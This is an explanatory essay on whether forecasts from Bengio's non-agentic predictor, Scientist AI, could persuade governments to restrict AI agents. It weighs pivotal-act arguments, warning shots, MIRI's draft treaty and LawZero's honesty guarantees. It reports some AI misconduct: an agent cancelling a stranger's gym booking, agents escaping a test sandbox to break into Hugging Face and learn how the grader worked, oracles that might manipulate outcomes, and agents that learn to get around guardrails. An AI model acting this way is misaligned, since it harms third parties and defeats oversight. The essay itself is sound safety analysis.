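# Can credible AI risk forecasts persuade governments to restrict AI agents?

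## The proposal and the objection it answers

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps to reach a goal. The leading AI companies are building agents, and some AI researchers think that sufficiently capable ones could escape human control and even cause human extinction. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, wants to instead build an AI that only answers questions with probabilities. Critics object that such a system would do nothing about the agents that everyone else is building. One answer is that its forecasts could persuade governments to restrict agents. Whether that could work depends at least as much on forecasting and politics as on AI.

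### Agents and predictors

An AI agent has more room to surprise people than a chatbot that answers a question and stops. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe agents as systems that receive a goal and work out how to reach it themselves, sometimes in ways no human foresaw or authorised. In one of their cases, an Australian asked his agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waitlist for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so it cancelled the reservation of the person at the front of the queue and then could not restore it.

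In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say that a system's degree of agency depends on how goal-directed it is, how intelligent it is and what "affordances" it has, meaning the range of actions open to it. In their example, a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world because they have no affordances.

A non-agentic predictor is an AI system that only answers questions with probabilities. Its developers do not train it to bring about any outcome. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write the output as Q(y | x), the system's estimate of the probability that a statement y is true given some context x. The user supplies x and y and decides what to do with the estimate.

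Suppose a company has a security hole in its software. If someone there asked an agent to close it, the agent might write a patch, install it, notice that a service had gone down and try something else until the hole was closed. They could instead ask a predictor for the probability that installing a particular patch would interrupt an essential service. The predictor might answer 4%, and somebody would then have to decide whether to install the patch. Lu and Bengio use a software patch to show that the two kinds of system can also work together, with an agent proposing the patch and a predictor estimating how likely it is to do harm.

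LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio leads, is developing his predictor, which he calls Scientist AI. Its training never rewards it for what its answers cause in the world, so the training should not push it towards forecasts that bring about one outcome rather than another.

People disagree about how clearly predictors can be separated from agents. In the forum discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter pointed out that a program that grades chess moves becomes a chess player once someone uses its grades to choose moves. Another replied that the difference depends on how a system is trained. In this commenter's view, a system that learns from a company's stock price over many years will almost certainly come to steer the world toward some outcome, while one that learns only from a score on its own outputs is much less likely to. Both accepted that there is a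 spectrum between the two. Bengio and colleagues also concede in the 2025 paper that a user could turn their predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and feeding back the results. A law against dangerous agents would therefore also have to cover what people build around predictors.

### The objection and the reply

The objection is that a safe predictor, however good, does not stop other developers from building dangerous agents, and its existence will not prevent a catastrophe if one of them does.

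Bengio has met a version of this objection many times. Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2026 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, wrote that the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI had until recently been that the world wants agents and Scientist AI is not one. Bengio has two technical answers. Companies could use the predictor as a guardrail that blocks an agent's proposed action when the probability of harm is too high, and later his group hopes to build safe agents out of the predictor itself. Both answers help developers who want to be safe but do little about those who don't. Bengio acknowledged this in the interview, saying that somebody who wanted AIs to replace humanity could simply remove the guardrail. He concluded that technical safety is not enough and that the world also needs international agreements.

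People who press the objection often put it in terms of a pivotal act. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) defines this as a single world-changing act that is enough to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. In arguments about AI, it usually means an action by one developer that prevents anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. The stock example, destroying all the world's GPUs (the chips on which AI systems run), comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He holds that there are no weak pivotal acts, meaning ones that need only an AI too weak to be dangerous. Critch agrees, but takes this as a reason to prefer what he calls a pivotal process, in which many states and companies each carry out part of the change. He thinks this is safer and more practical than one laboratory acting alone, though he does not predict that it will succeed.

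The reply to the objection is that the predictor does not have to stop anyone itself. If its forecasts are well calibrated and hard to dispute, they could persuade states to restrict AI agents, and then no single developer would need to stop its rivals by force. A restriction here means a binding limit on building or running agents above some level of capability, so a voluntary pledge would not count.

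The 2025 paper from Bengio's group lists three main uses for the predictor: a tool for scientists, a guardrail for agents, and an aid to research on building smarter AIs safely. Persuading governments is not among them, though the paper does express the hope that countries will find it easier to agree on rules if they can get many of AI's benefits without the danger. An earlier essay, *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, similarly claimed that coordination would become easier if everyone stayed with "oracles", an older name for question-answering AIs. Both arguments depend on having a safe substitute for agents, whereas the reply examined here depends on forecasts and would still apply if the predictor could do none of the work companies want agents to do.

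### What the forecasts would have to be like

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. A weather service that announces a 10% chance of rain on 200 different days is well calibrated if it rains on about 20 of them. Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, so a single wet day is almost no evidence for or against it. A useful forecaster must also distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. If it rains one day in ten, a service that announces 10% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

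A conditional forecast is a probability on the assumption that a government does, or does not, adopt a stated policy. Officials would need these in pairs. Suppose the predictor put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2035 at 3%. That is alarming, but it does not tell a minister what to do. If it put the chance at 3% without a limit on agents and 0.5% with one, the minister would know roughly what the limit was worth. (Both figures are invented.)

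Human forecasters already produce something close to this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the probability of a deadly AI-related global catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. By 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%. But these forecasts are conditional on the pace of progress, which no government sets directly, so they don't estimate how much any particular law would help.

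Pairs of this kind are easy to misread. Governments might restrict agents mainly in futures where the danger was already obvious. Catastrophe could then be more common in futures with a restriction than without one, even though the restriction helped every time. An official needs a forecast of what would happen if the government imposed the limit, with everything else as it stands. Researchers use drug trials to answer the same kind of question about a drug.

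Publishing a forecast can also change the event it predicts. If enough voters trust an AI's prediction of who will win an election, the prediction may decide the result, so either of two opposite predictions could have come true. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his remedy is to make the forecast conditional on its own publication, by asking what will happen if the system gives this answer. A warning can instead help prevent the event it predicts. If a forecast of catastrophe frightens governments into acting, the catastrophe may not happen, and to outsiders the forecast will look much like a false alarm.

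### The chain

Set out in full, the reply has six links:

1. The predictor exists before the dangerous agents do.
2. Its forecasts of the risk are accurate.
3. Outsiders can check that the forecasts are accurate and honest.
4. Officials believe them.
5. Belief leads to restriction at home.
6. Rival states restrict too, in time.

The timing depends on two dates that nobody knows. Bengio said in the interview that LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and expected hundreds of millions before long, mostly from governments. He thought this would be enough for a proof of concept, but that training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions. Because the timing is uncertain, his group follows an approach it calls "anytime preparedness", working on quick, rough versions and slow, rigorous ones in parallel so that the best available version is ready whenever it is needed.

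In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers are calibrated and non-strategic, meaning that they depend on its data and starting assumptions and not on what the answers will cause. An honest predictor can still be wrong because it has too little data or bad assumptions, and the paper's safety argument does not cover such mistakes. An official also has to worry that a system might answer thousands of ordinary questions well but distort its answer to the one about AI catastrophe. Checking therefore needs its own link in the argument, with evidence that satisfies people who did not build the predictor and, eventually, people who work for a rival government.

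Even good evidence may not persuade governments. Bengio said he had spoken with at least a dozen governments in the previous year, and that their biggest mistake was to picture future AI as a slightly better version of today's. In his experience, spending hours with one person changes minds much more than newspaper articles and television interviews do. A warning shot, which is a harmful but survivable incident that shows a danger is real, could persuade governments instead of a forecast. A possible example occurred in the summer of 2026. According to Lu and Bengio, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the test's grader worked so that their answers would look legitimate.

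Officials can accept a forecast and still not restrict AI agents. Bengio says regulation is currently lacking because governments expect safety rules to slow their own companies and give foreign ones an advantage. If he is right, whether a government restricts agents depends partly on what it expects other states to do.

He compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. An assurance game is more hopeful because each side prefers to hold back if and only if it expects the other to do so. For rival states to restrict agents together, a shared belief in the danger would have to change their preferences enough to turn the dilemma into an assurance game, and each would then need a way to verify that the other was keeping its word. They would also face threshold uncertainty, not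 knowing at what point continued activity would trigger a catastrophe. Two governments could agree that some future agent will be too dangerous to build but disagree about whether it is the next one. Agreement in principle would therefore not be enough, because a restriction would be useless if it came after that agent was built.

The reply fails if any one of its six links breaks. If each link had a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about 53% of the time. At 80% per link, the figure falls to 26%. These numbers only illustrate how quickly doubts add up. It would be a mistake to guess the six probabilities separately and multiply them, because the links depend on one another. Officials will more readily believe a predictor whose record outsiders have checked, and a government that believes a forecast will find restriction easier if its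 rival has seen the same evidence. A critic who doubts each link for the same underlying reason would be counting that reason six times. A bad enough warning shot might also persuade governments to restrict agents without any predictor, though the forecasts would then have contributed little.

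## The case that forecasts are too weak to stop other developers

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known version of the objection in June 2022, before Bengio proposed Scientist AI. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists reasons he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can, to kill everyone. Several are reasons he thinks a safe AI would not help.

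### Why someone has to stop the next developer

Yudkowsky expects dangerous AI to get steadily easier to build because AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He thinks that two years after one developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Even if every powerful developer held back, he expects weaker ones to gain that ability eventually. In his view, an agreement could prevent this only by completely halting progress in both hardware and software worldwide.

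This is why he has little patience for plans to use AI only for tasks that seem safe. A sponge is also very safe, he says, but building one "does not prevent Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later". (Facebook's laboratory is his stock example of a careless rival, because he thought its leaders openly disdained talk of AI safety.)

Yudkowsky concludes that whoever gets AGI first must use it for a "pivotal act" that stops other developers from building a dangerous one, while few others have it. He doesn't advocate destroying the world's GPUs, but uses the idea as a slightly high estimate of how powerful an AI would have to be to stop them. An AI that powerful could also kill everyone, so like a nuclear reactor, it would be safe only as long as its design worked. Its developers also couldn't let it practise by failing a thousand times to destroy every GPU, because people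 would notice.

A weak AI would avoid these dangers, but Yudkowsky rejects the idea of a "weak pivotal act", in which an AI too weak to be dangerous stops other developers from building a dangerous one. He dismisses a suggestion to try persuasion by letting GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, loose on Twitter "to provide scientifically literate arguments about everything". He says this would be cool but wouldn't stop Facebook's laboratory, and that if something did stop Facebook, an open-source group might destroy the world a year later.

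The Twitter idea is the closest thing in *AGI Ruin* to the reply about forecasts. But officials could check a predictor's earlier forecasts against what happened, while an AI that argues on Twitter has no record anyone can check, and the public has always had plenty of arguments. Yudkowsky gives no separate reason for thinking that persuasion would fail. He treats it as a case of a general rule, so his dismissal depends entirely on his argument for that rule.

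### Could people do it without the AI?

Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI that is safe only because it is weak can do nothing important that a determined group of people could not do without it.
2. So if such an AI could stop every other developer, people could stop them without it.
3. People can't, because the other developers don't want to stop and are about as capable as anyone who opposes them.
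4. So no such AI could stop them either.

The argument's most doubtful claim is its first, that a predictor is safe only if it is weak. One objection is that a predictor would be safe because its training gives it no goals, so it could forecast far better than any person and still be harmless. Yudkowsky would not readily accept this. He thinks an AI much smarter than people could probably escape their control merely by producing outputs that they look at. If he is right, any predictor strong enough to be useful is dangerous. This dispute is about what training does to an AI, so evidence about governments will not settle it.

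Persuasion depends on who is speaking as well as on ability. A police officer can often tell that a driver is drunk. A breathalyser is much less intelligent than the officer, but a court may accept its reading and reject the officer's opinion, because technicians have tested the device and it has no stake in the case. Anyone can already claim that a limit on agents would cut the risk of catastrophe from 3% to 0.5%, but very few people could show that their earlier forecasts were accurate and that they gain nothing from this one. If officials hesitate because the people warning them might be mistaken, or might want funding or an advantage over a competitor, a predictor might supply the missing credibility without being clever enough to be dangerous.

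But a breathalyser is only useful because there is already a law against drunk driving and police to enforce it. Governments may already think the danger is serious, but not restrict AI agents because they expect a rival to go ahead, can't see inside other countries' data centres, or want the money. If so, a more credible forecast would change little, and Yudkowsky's conclusion would still hold even though his argument for it was too quick.

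### Soares on warning shots

Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. He thinks governments fail to act even when the evidence is overwhelming. In early 2021 he advised people in the effective altruism movement, many of whom worry about AI, to treat the COVID pandemic as a practice run. He argued that if they could not get the world to ban gain-of-function research (which makes viruses more dangerous in the laboratory) after a pandemic that killed tens of millions, they would never get it to coordinate on AI. Soares (2022) reports in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* that they achieved "approximately nothing".

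Soares chose this test because it looked easy. Governments often fund the laboratories, and he thought only a handful of researchers had any interest in continuing the work. With AI, enormous economic forces favour rushing ahead, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is "much murkier and more abstract".

Soares's example is still only one case. Readers of his post replied that governments had acted on the Y2K bug and the risk of asteroid impacts, and one who had worked on pandemic policy in Britain thought policy was easy to influence. A defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so a plan that relies on governments needs at least one government to do better than any ever has.

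Researchers still disagree about whether a laboratory accident started the pandemic. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this shouldn't matter, since even a remote chance that such research had killed millions of people was reason enough to ban the riskiest experiments. If they are right, a ban was the correct decision across the whole range of plausible probabilities. The pandemic therefore counts against forecasts in particular, because governments did not need a better forecast to make that decision, and giving them one might not have helped.

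Soares also mentions another possible explanation, that the advisers who wanted restrictions were too young and little known, and would have been heeded with 20 more years of seniority. He has some sympathy for this view, but doubts that good advisers make much difference. If the advisers did fail because they lacked credibility, a predictor with thousands of accurate forecasts might gain that credibility in less than 20 years.

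A predictor might also help people agree on what an incident means. Gwern Branwen, quoted by a reader in the discussion of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, says that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because people may disagree about whether an incident is a warning shot or a minor bug. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that if a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies might say that the world urgently needed a smarter AI to defend against pandemics. Officials could ask a predictor for the probability of catastrophe with and without the smarter AI. Without such help, they would have to choose between the companies' interpretation and the critics'.

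Soares is less dismissive of warning shots in the supplement than he was in 2022. He and Yudkowsky now say that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, if people in government were already prepared. They compare this with how American officials who already wanted to topple the Iraqi government used the September 11 attacks as their opportunity. Forecasts could be part of that preparation. They might have little effect in an ordinary year but considerable effect in the month after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in.

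In a passage quoted by a reader under Soares's post, Yudkowsky says he would be more cheerful about a few great powers controlling AGI if more powerful AGI produced no more wealth, if it were made entirely of hardware, without software that keeps getting more efficient, and if "the button on AGIs that destroyed the world was clearly labeled". A good predictor might help to label the button by estimating which system would be the first one too dangerous to build. It would not reduce the wealth that more powerful AGI produces or stop the software from getting more efficient.

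### Governments that want their own

Alarm might also lead governments to build AGI themselves instead of restricting it. Some critics expect that a government that had seen an AI nearly take over would start its own AGI project, even if it understood the risk, because it would think that others were being reckless and that it could do better. A defence ministry that believes an AI could overpower every army may well want to be the first to have one.

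Officials therefore need to believe not only that AI is powerful, but also that nobody, including their own scientists, could control it. A predictor could address this more directly than an incident could, because officials could ask for a forecast about their own project. If the probability of losing control were about the same whoever built the AI, officials would have little reason to want to be first. But an honest predictor might estimate that a careful government project would be much safer than a careless company's, and that forecast could start a race even if it were accurate.

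### Critch's reply

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, agrees with much of Yudkowsky's premise. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he accepts that if one group builds a safe AGI and the world lets other projects carry on, one of them will probably cause human extinction. But he denies that the first group must therefore shut the others down by force. He says a company will probably develop abilities that surprise people well before it has AGI. It can demonstrate them to neutral, influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and these outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

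He also thinks planning to use force would make things worse, because other developers would fear an attack and race harder, and the group would have to recruit people willing to sabotage other companies.

Critch's demonstrations, like the predictor's forecasts, are meant to give evidence to people with the authority to act on it. One reader answered that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan". In this reader's view, people who favour pivotal acts have considered regulation but are much more pessimistic about convincing global institutions, and telling them that a problem is the UN's job doesn't help if they have no way to make the UN care.

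Yudkowsky objected that a legitimate process can hide the same use of force. Critch's example in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* is an "AI immune system", in which devices around the world use electromagnetic pulses to shut down equipment running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he talks about burning GPUs to be frank that such things are scary.

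Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, takes a position between them. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he says that safe AI systems could reduce the danger partly by "convincingly demonstrating the risk posed by unaligned AI", without any single act being decisive. He thinks someone would need to know a great deal about government to be confident that seizing overwhelming power is more realistic than ordinary policy influence, and that Yudkowsky doesn't seem to know enough. But he concedes that even with a consensus about the risk, there is a good chance that the world would respond in a totally unproductive way, and COVID had made him more pessimistic about this.

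### The critics' own treaty

Since then, Yudkowsky and Soares have themselves turned to persuading governments. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky had announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). A year later, he called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. He wrote that such a large request can succeed only if policymakers realise that their own children will otherwise die (Yudkowsky, 2023, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*).

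MIRI (2024) explained the change in a strategy update. It had previously seen much more hope in a solution that relied on AI, because an international halt was so obviously difficult. It had since lost hope that technical research would succeed in time, and had found officials and the public more receptive than it expected. It still thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan looked worse.

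Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in September 2025. In November a team at MIRI followed it with a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft is much more specific than Critch's immune system. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China would start it and other countries would join later. It would ban training an AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, less than a tenth of the estimated figure for GPT-4. Owners of more than 16 top-end AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to move them into monitored facilities. The draft also restricts research into better chips and algorithms, which addresses Yudkowsky's old point that an agreement is only a delay unless hardware and software both stop improving. As a last resort,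 it would allow narrow cyber and military attacks on facilities that are developing superintelligence.

In their 2026 version, Scher and colleagues say the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but that the political will does not yet exist. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that such a treaty "might not be so hard" to ratify once the world is more aware of the danger. MIRI's summary lists a "sufficient appreciation for AI's dangers among policymakers" among the developments that could prompt rapid action.

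The argument that people could do anything a safe AI could depended on the claim that people cannot stop other developers now. MIRI now thinks success is very unlikely rather than impossible, so a predictor could still improve the odds. Raising the chance of a treaty from, hypothetically, 5% to 10% would not be a pivotal act, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who thinks the alternative is extinction.

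### What they still disagree about

Both sides now need states to believe in the danger and restrict AI together. They still disagree about whether an AI could make the warning more believable than people already can. By 2023 MIRI had been working on the dangers of AI for about 20 years, and it says that public statements by Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another eminent AI researcher, "seemed pivotal" in getting people to take the risk of extinction seriously. That suggests officials care a lot about who is warning them, so a trusted predictor might help. But Bengio and Hinton persuaded people without one, and the critics can reasonably ask how a predictor would persuade a minister who has heard from both and still not acted.

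Yudkowsky and Soares also disagree with Bengio about what should come first. They want governments to act on the existing evidence without waiting for anything clearer. Training Bengio's full-scale predictor would almost certainly exceed the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so it would need one of the draft's exemptions for narrow safety purposes. If governments adopted the treaty soon, they would be restricting AI without the predictor's help and might never let anyone build it. The predictor would matter most if governments refused to adopt the treaty, but developers could then keep building agents while LawZero trained it.

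## The case that a trusted predictor could move governments

A minister who has heard Bengio and Hinton has probably also heard respected researchers say that AI will be fine. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this disagreement makes it too easy to listen only to those who are reassuring. He thinks uncertainty about a catastrophe is reason enough for caution, but a minister who has to defend an expensive restriction may want more than one side's opinion. The strongest argument for a trusted predictor is that it could supply a forecast neither side can easily dismiss, and could then help the minister find a policy that works.

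Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, but parts of it have appeared. A commenter on an AI forum thought it would be an excellent plan to build an oracle and ask it how to avoid the risk from other people's agents. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, suggests asking the predictor whether a given policy would reduce carbon emissions. The argument here requires asking the same kind of question about AI catastrophe. Bengio says governments are more likely to regulate if the public is worried, but he doesn't claim that the predictor's forecasts would cause the worry.

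### What a predictor would add to human experts

Officials have reasons to discount human experts. Sceptics often say that people who warn of the danger have read too much science fiction, and Bengio says AI researchers, himself included, are biased towards feeling good about their own work. A predictor has no career, salary or shares that could bias its forecasts.

The people who build the predictor still have motives of their own. Bengio and colleagues thank the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause in developing the most powerful AI, for its support. They also concede that someone could choose the predictor's data or starting assumptions to steer its users towards harm, and their safety argument doesn't cover this. A sceptic could therefore accuse whoever picked the data of bias, rather than the forecaster. That would still be progress, because outsiders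 can inspect a dataset more easily than an expert's motives.

An expert on AI risk may make only a few checkable predictions in a career, while a predictor could publish thousands of forecasts about elections, drug trials and software failures before anyone knew the outcomes. It is harder to judge how well such a record would support a forecast of an unprecedented catastrophe, and Bengio declines to give a numerical estimate of that risk.

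Officials could question a predictor for as long as they liked, whereas no expert has time to do this with every official in every government. Scientist AI's design includes an "Explainer", which proposes statements relevant to a question, and the predictor then assigns them probabilities. Suppose, using invented figures, that the predictor put the risk of catastrophe at 3%. An official might find that this depended mostly on a 40% chance that agents will learn to copy themselves out of a company's data centre, and ask what the risk would be if they couldn't. The Explainer can propose misleading arguments without doing much damage, because the predictor assesses each statement separately. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to a court assessing a case that someone else has put together.

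Finally, an official could get a forecast for every policy under consideration, whereas an expert report usually recommends one or two. A predictor could estimate the risk under a licensing scheme, a cap on computing power or a treaty between only the United States and China, then estimate it again with one clause changed. LawZero bases its design on causal models, which suit questions about a policy's effects.

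Fornasiere and colleagues propose barring users of the public version of Scientist AI from asking how agents, including people, would behave. Otherwise, someone could get a recipe for LSD by asking what an expert chemist would do. But almost every forecast about restricting AI depends on how companies, rival states or AI agents would behave. Officials would therefore need special access to ask such questions, and the public could not check the answers by asking the same questions.

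### A safe alternative would make restriction cheaper

Bengio makes a separate argument that doesn't require anyone to believe a forecast. He told 80,000 Hours that companies currently don't know how to stay competitive while giving strong safety guarantees. A government that demanded such guarantees would in effect be banning advanced agents, and would worry about giving foreign companies the lead. If someone built a competitive AI that was demonstrably safe, governments could more easily require every developer to convince independent scientists that its system was safe. Bengio would still want a law, because some companies would do the dangerous thing even with a good alternative available.

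In the simplest terms, a government that weighs costs and benefits will restrict agents if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

where p₀ is the probability of catastrophe without the restriction, p₁ is the probability with it, L is the loss from a catastrophe and C is what the restriction costs. Forecasts tell the government about p₀ and p₁. A safe alternative lowers C, so it might move a minister who already accepts the danger and would learn little from another forecast.

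The alternative would have to do the work companies want agents to do. Bengio says the safe agent he hopes to build might take years rather than months and would need about as much computing power as the best existing models. He expects it to be more capable than those models because it would reason in explicit, checkable steps. Wiblin was sceptical, since companies would presumably be investing in the idea if that were true. Bengio answered that companies were focused on small improvements to their current methods and that he had not yet published the mathematics. He has since published it for the predictor, but he and his colleagues have not tested their claim that the predictor could keep the abilities of an ordinary language model.

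Bengio wants a coalition of countries to pay for such a system, partly because it would give them something to trade in international negotiations. A coalition might also help with trust, since a rival would find it harder to dismiss a jointly run predictor as one government's tool.

### Why its answers might be honest

The case for believing the predictor begins with its training data. Developers first train ordinary language models to imitate text, so the models may pick up people's mistakes and motives along with their knowledge. LawZero plans to label every record before training its predictor. According to *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero would label direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven mathematical results as facts. It would label everything else as a "communication act", a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example,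 it is true that the Flat Earth Society has claimed that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, even though the claim is false.

The predictor then has to explain why people said what they said. If a thousand people say that a drug works, perhaps it does, or perhaps the manufacturer paid them. Training always includes the truth of the claim among the possible explanations, so the predictor has to give it a probability. Users can later ask whether the drug works, using the format reserved for facts, and should get an estimate about the drug instead of an imitation of what somebody would say. A thousand essays predicting an AI catastrophe, or a thousand reassuring press releases, would likewise be direct evidence about their writers and only indirect evidence about AI.

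This format has to work in politics, where the predictor's data would be mostly communication acts, as well as in mathematics and science, where verified facts are plentiful. When Wiblin asked whether it would carry over, Bengio said that if it didn't, the predictor would be uncertain and give probabilities far from 0 and 1. That is sensible for most questions but awkward for this one, because a 30% chance of catastrophe is alarming when it reflects strong evidence but much less informative when it reflects ignorance. Bengio plans to have the predictor also give an estimate of how reliable each answer is, and officials would need that figure too.

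The target of training is a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability one should give a statement after starting from certain assumptions and taking all the evidence into account:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here P₀, the "prior", represents the starting assumptions, which favour simpler explanations, and Dₙ is the set of n labelled records. The predictor's estimate, Q(y | x), approximates Pₙ(y | x). Training penalises the gap between them, and no term in the formula depends on whether anyone will like the answer.

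Accuracy alone would not make a forecaster honest. LawZero gives the example of a Brazil footballer who wants to predict the World Cup correctly. He could predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. Bengio sees the same flaw in earlier proposals to reward oracles when their predictions come true. Such an oracle might learn to make the world easier to predict, in the worst case by getting everyone killed.

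LawZero's remedy is "consequence-invariance": training never rewards the predictor for what its answers cause. Developers score it only on a fixed set of records. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. The chance of a step up equals whatever the predictor forecasts, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so a scheming predictor could steer the number to +5 by forecasting 75% when the number is below +5 and 25% when it is above. Up and down are mirror images here, so a consequence-invariant predictor has to treat them alike. If it pulled the number towards +5 from one side of zero, it would have to pull equally hard towards −5 from the other. It could still steer the number to zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

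Two opposite forecasts about a treaty might each come true if published, so the software around the predictor would have to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues would let the software choose the less harmful one, under explicit rules that people can audit, while Fornasiere and colleagues suggest the one that commits least about the future. A rival government might reasonably object to a forecast chosen because it would do good, even if it came true.

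Consequence-invariance also limits how anyone can use the predictor's public record. Outsiders can score its published forecasts, but LawZero must not keep whichever version scores best, because that would select for the consequences of the forecasts. Governments would create the same problem if they adopted whichever of several predictors had the best record. Developers can safely compare versions on past events, whose outcomes no forecast can change, and can add new outcomes to the records they use to train a later predictor.

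### What the safety argument proves

Training only approximates its target, so a predictor trained toward an honest target may still not be honest. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to limit the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor.

Bengio and colleagues assume that the predictor works with a guardrail, which is software that checks each answer before releasing it. The software uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the risk of a harm the designers have specified. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working and estimates a 30% chance that telling the user so would cause harm, so the software withholds the answer. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it would raise the risk of the specified harm by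 more than an allowed amount, even with this guardrail. A predictor would usually have to underestimate harm repeatedly to be dangerous in this sense.

Their main theorem is

probability of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. To use invented numbers, if one in a billion were dangerous and training could make them at most a thousand times more common, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

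The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions. Bengio and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that both quantities are small, which is harder to show. For R_shell, they imagine a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. If seriously harming 100 users took 100 critical messages to each, the predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 messages. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

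Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume that the mistakes are independent. They might not be, because a single flaw, such as a tendency to overlook harm that builds up slowly, could produce all 10,000. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors might not be rare if training barely penalises the errors that make them dangerous.

For C_bad, they argue that consequence-invariant training gives no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. Nobody can calculate either quantity directly. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones, but finding none would not prove that they are rare. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he is aiming for something like 99.999% safety from deception. No measurement yet supports a figure like that. LawZero (2026) said when it announced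 the paper that the formal case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee.

Even if both quantities are tiny, the theorem gives an official only limited assurance about a single forecast, because it concerns harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones. One honest mistake could lead the predictor to put the risk of catastrophe at 0.3% when the evidence supported 3%, and a government might do nothing as a result. The official would have some reason to think that a wrong forecast was not a deliberate lie, but would still have to look for errors. One way is to ask the predictor for the probability of each step that could lead to a catastrophe. If it gave every step a high probability but the catastrophe itself a very low one, something would be wrong.

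### Hidden agents and rival theories

Bengio plans to build an agent that chooses actions the predictor rates as likely to achieve the user's goal without causing harm. He admits that an agent trained separately might learn to find harmful proposals that the guardrail wrongly approves, much as people find ways around chatbots' safety training. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail as one network so that the agent does not learn to exploit questions on which the guardrail is unreliable.

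That might make LawZero's own agent safe, but it would not restrain a thief or a foreign government that copied the predictor and built a different agent around it. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees do not prevent this. A predictor good enough to persuade governments would therefore need good security, and outsiders would have to test it by sending it questions rather than by examining a copy.

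A goal-seeking process could also arise by accident inside the network and distort its answers. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would have to show up in the Explainer's written reasoning or sustain a coordinated pattern of errors, which they think is extremely unlikely. They concede that the network could hold beliefs it cannot put into words, which their method would not reveal.

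Another difficulty is that several theories may fit the data equally well. A human scientist would look for an experiment to decide between them. Fornasiere and colleagues say that Scientist AI would average over the theories instead, because it has no drive to seek such an experiment. This helps keep it from acting on the world, but the forecast then depends on how much weight each theory gets.

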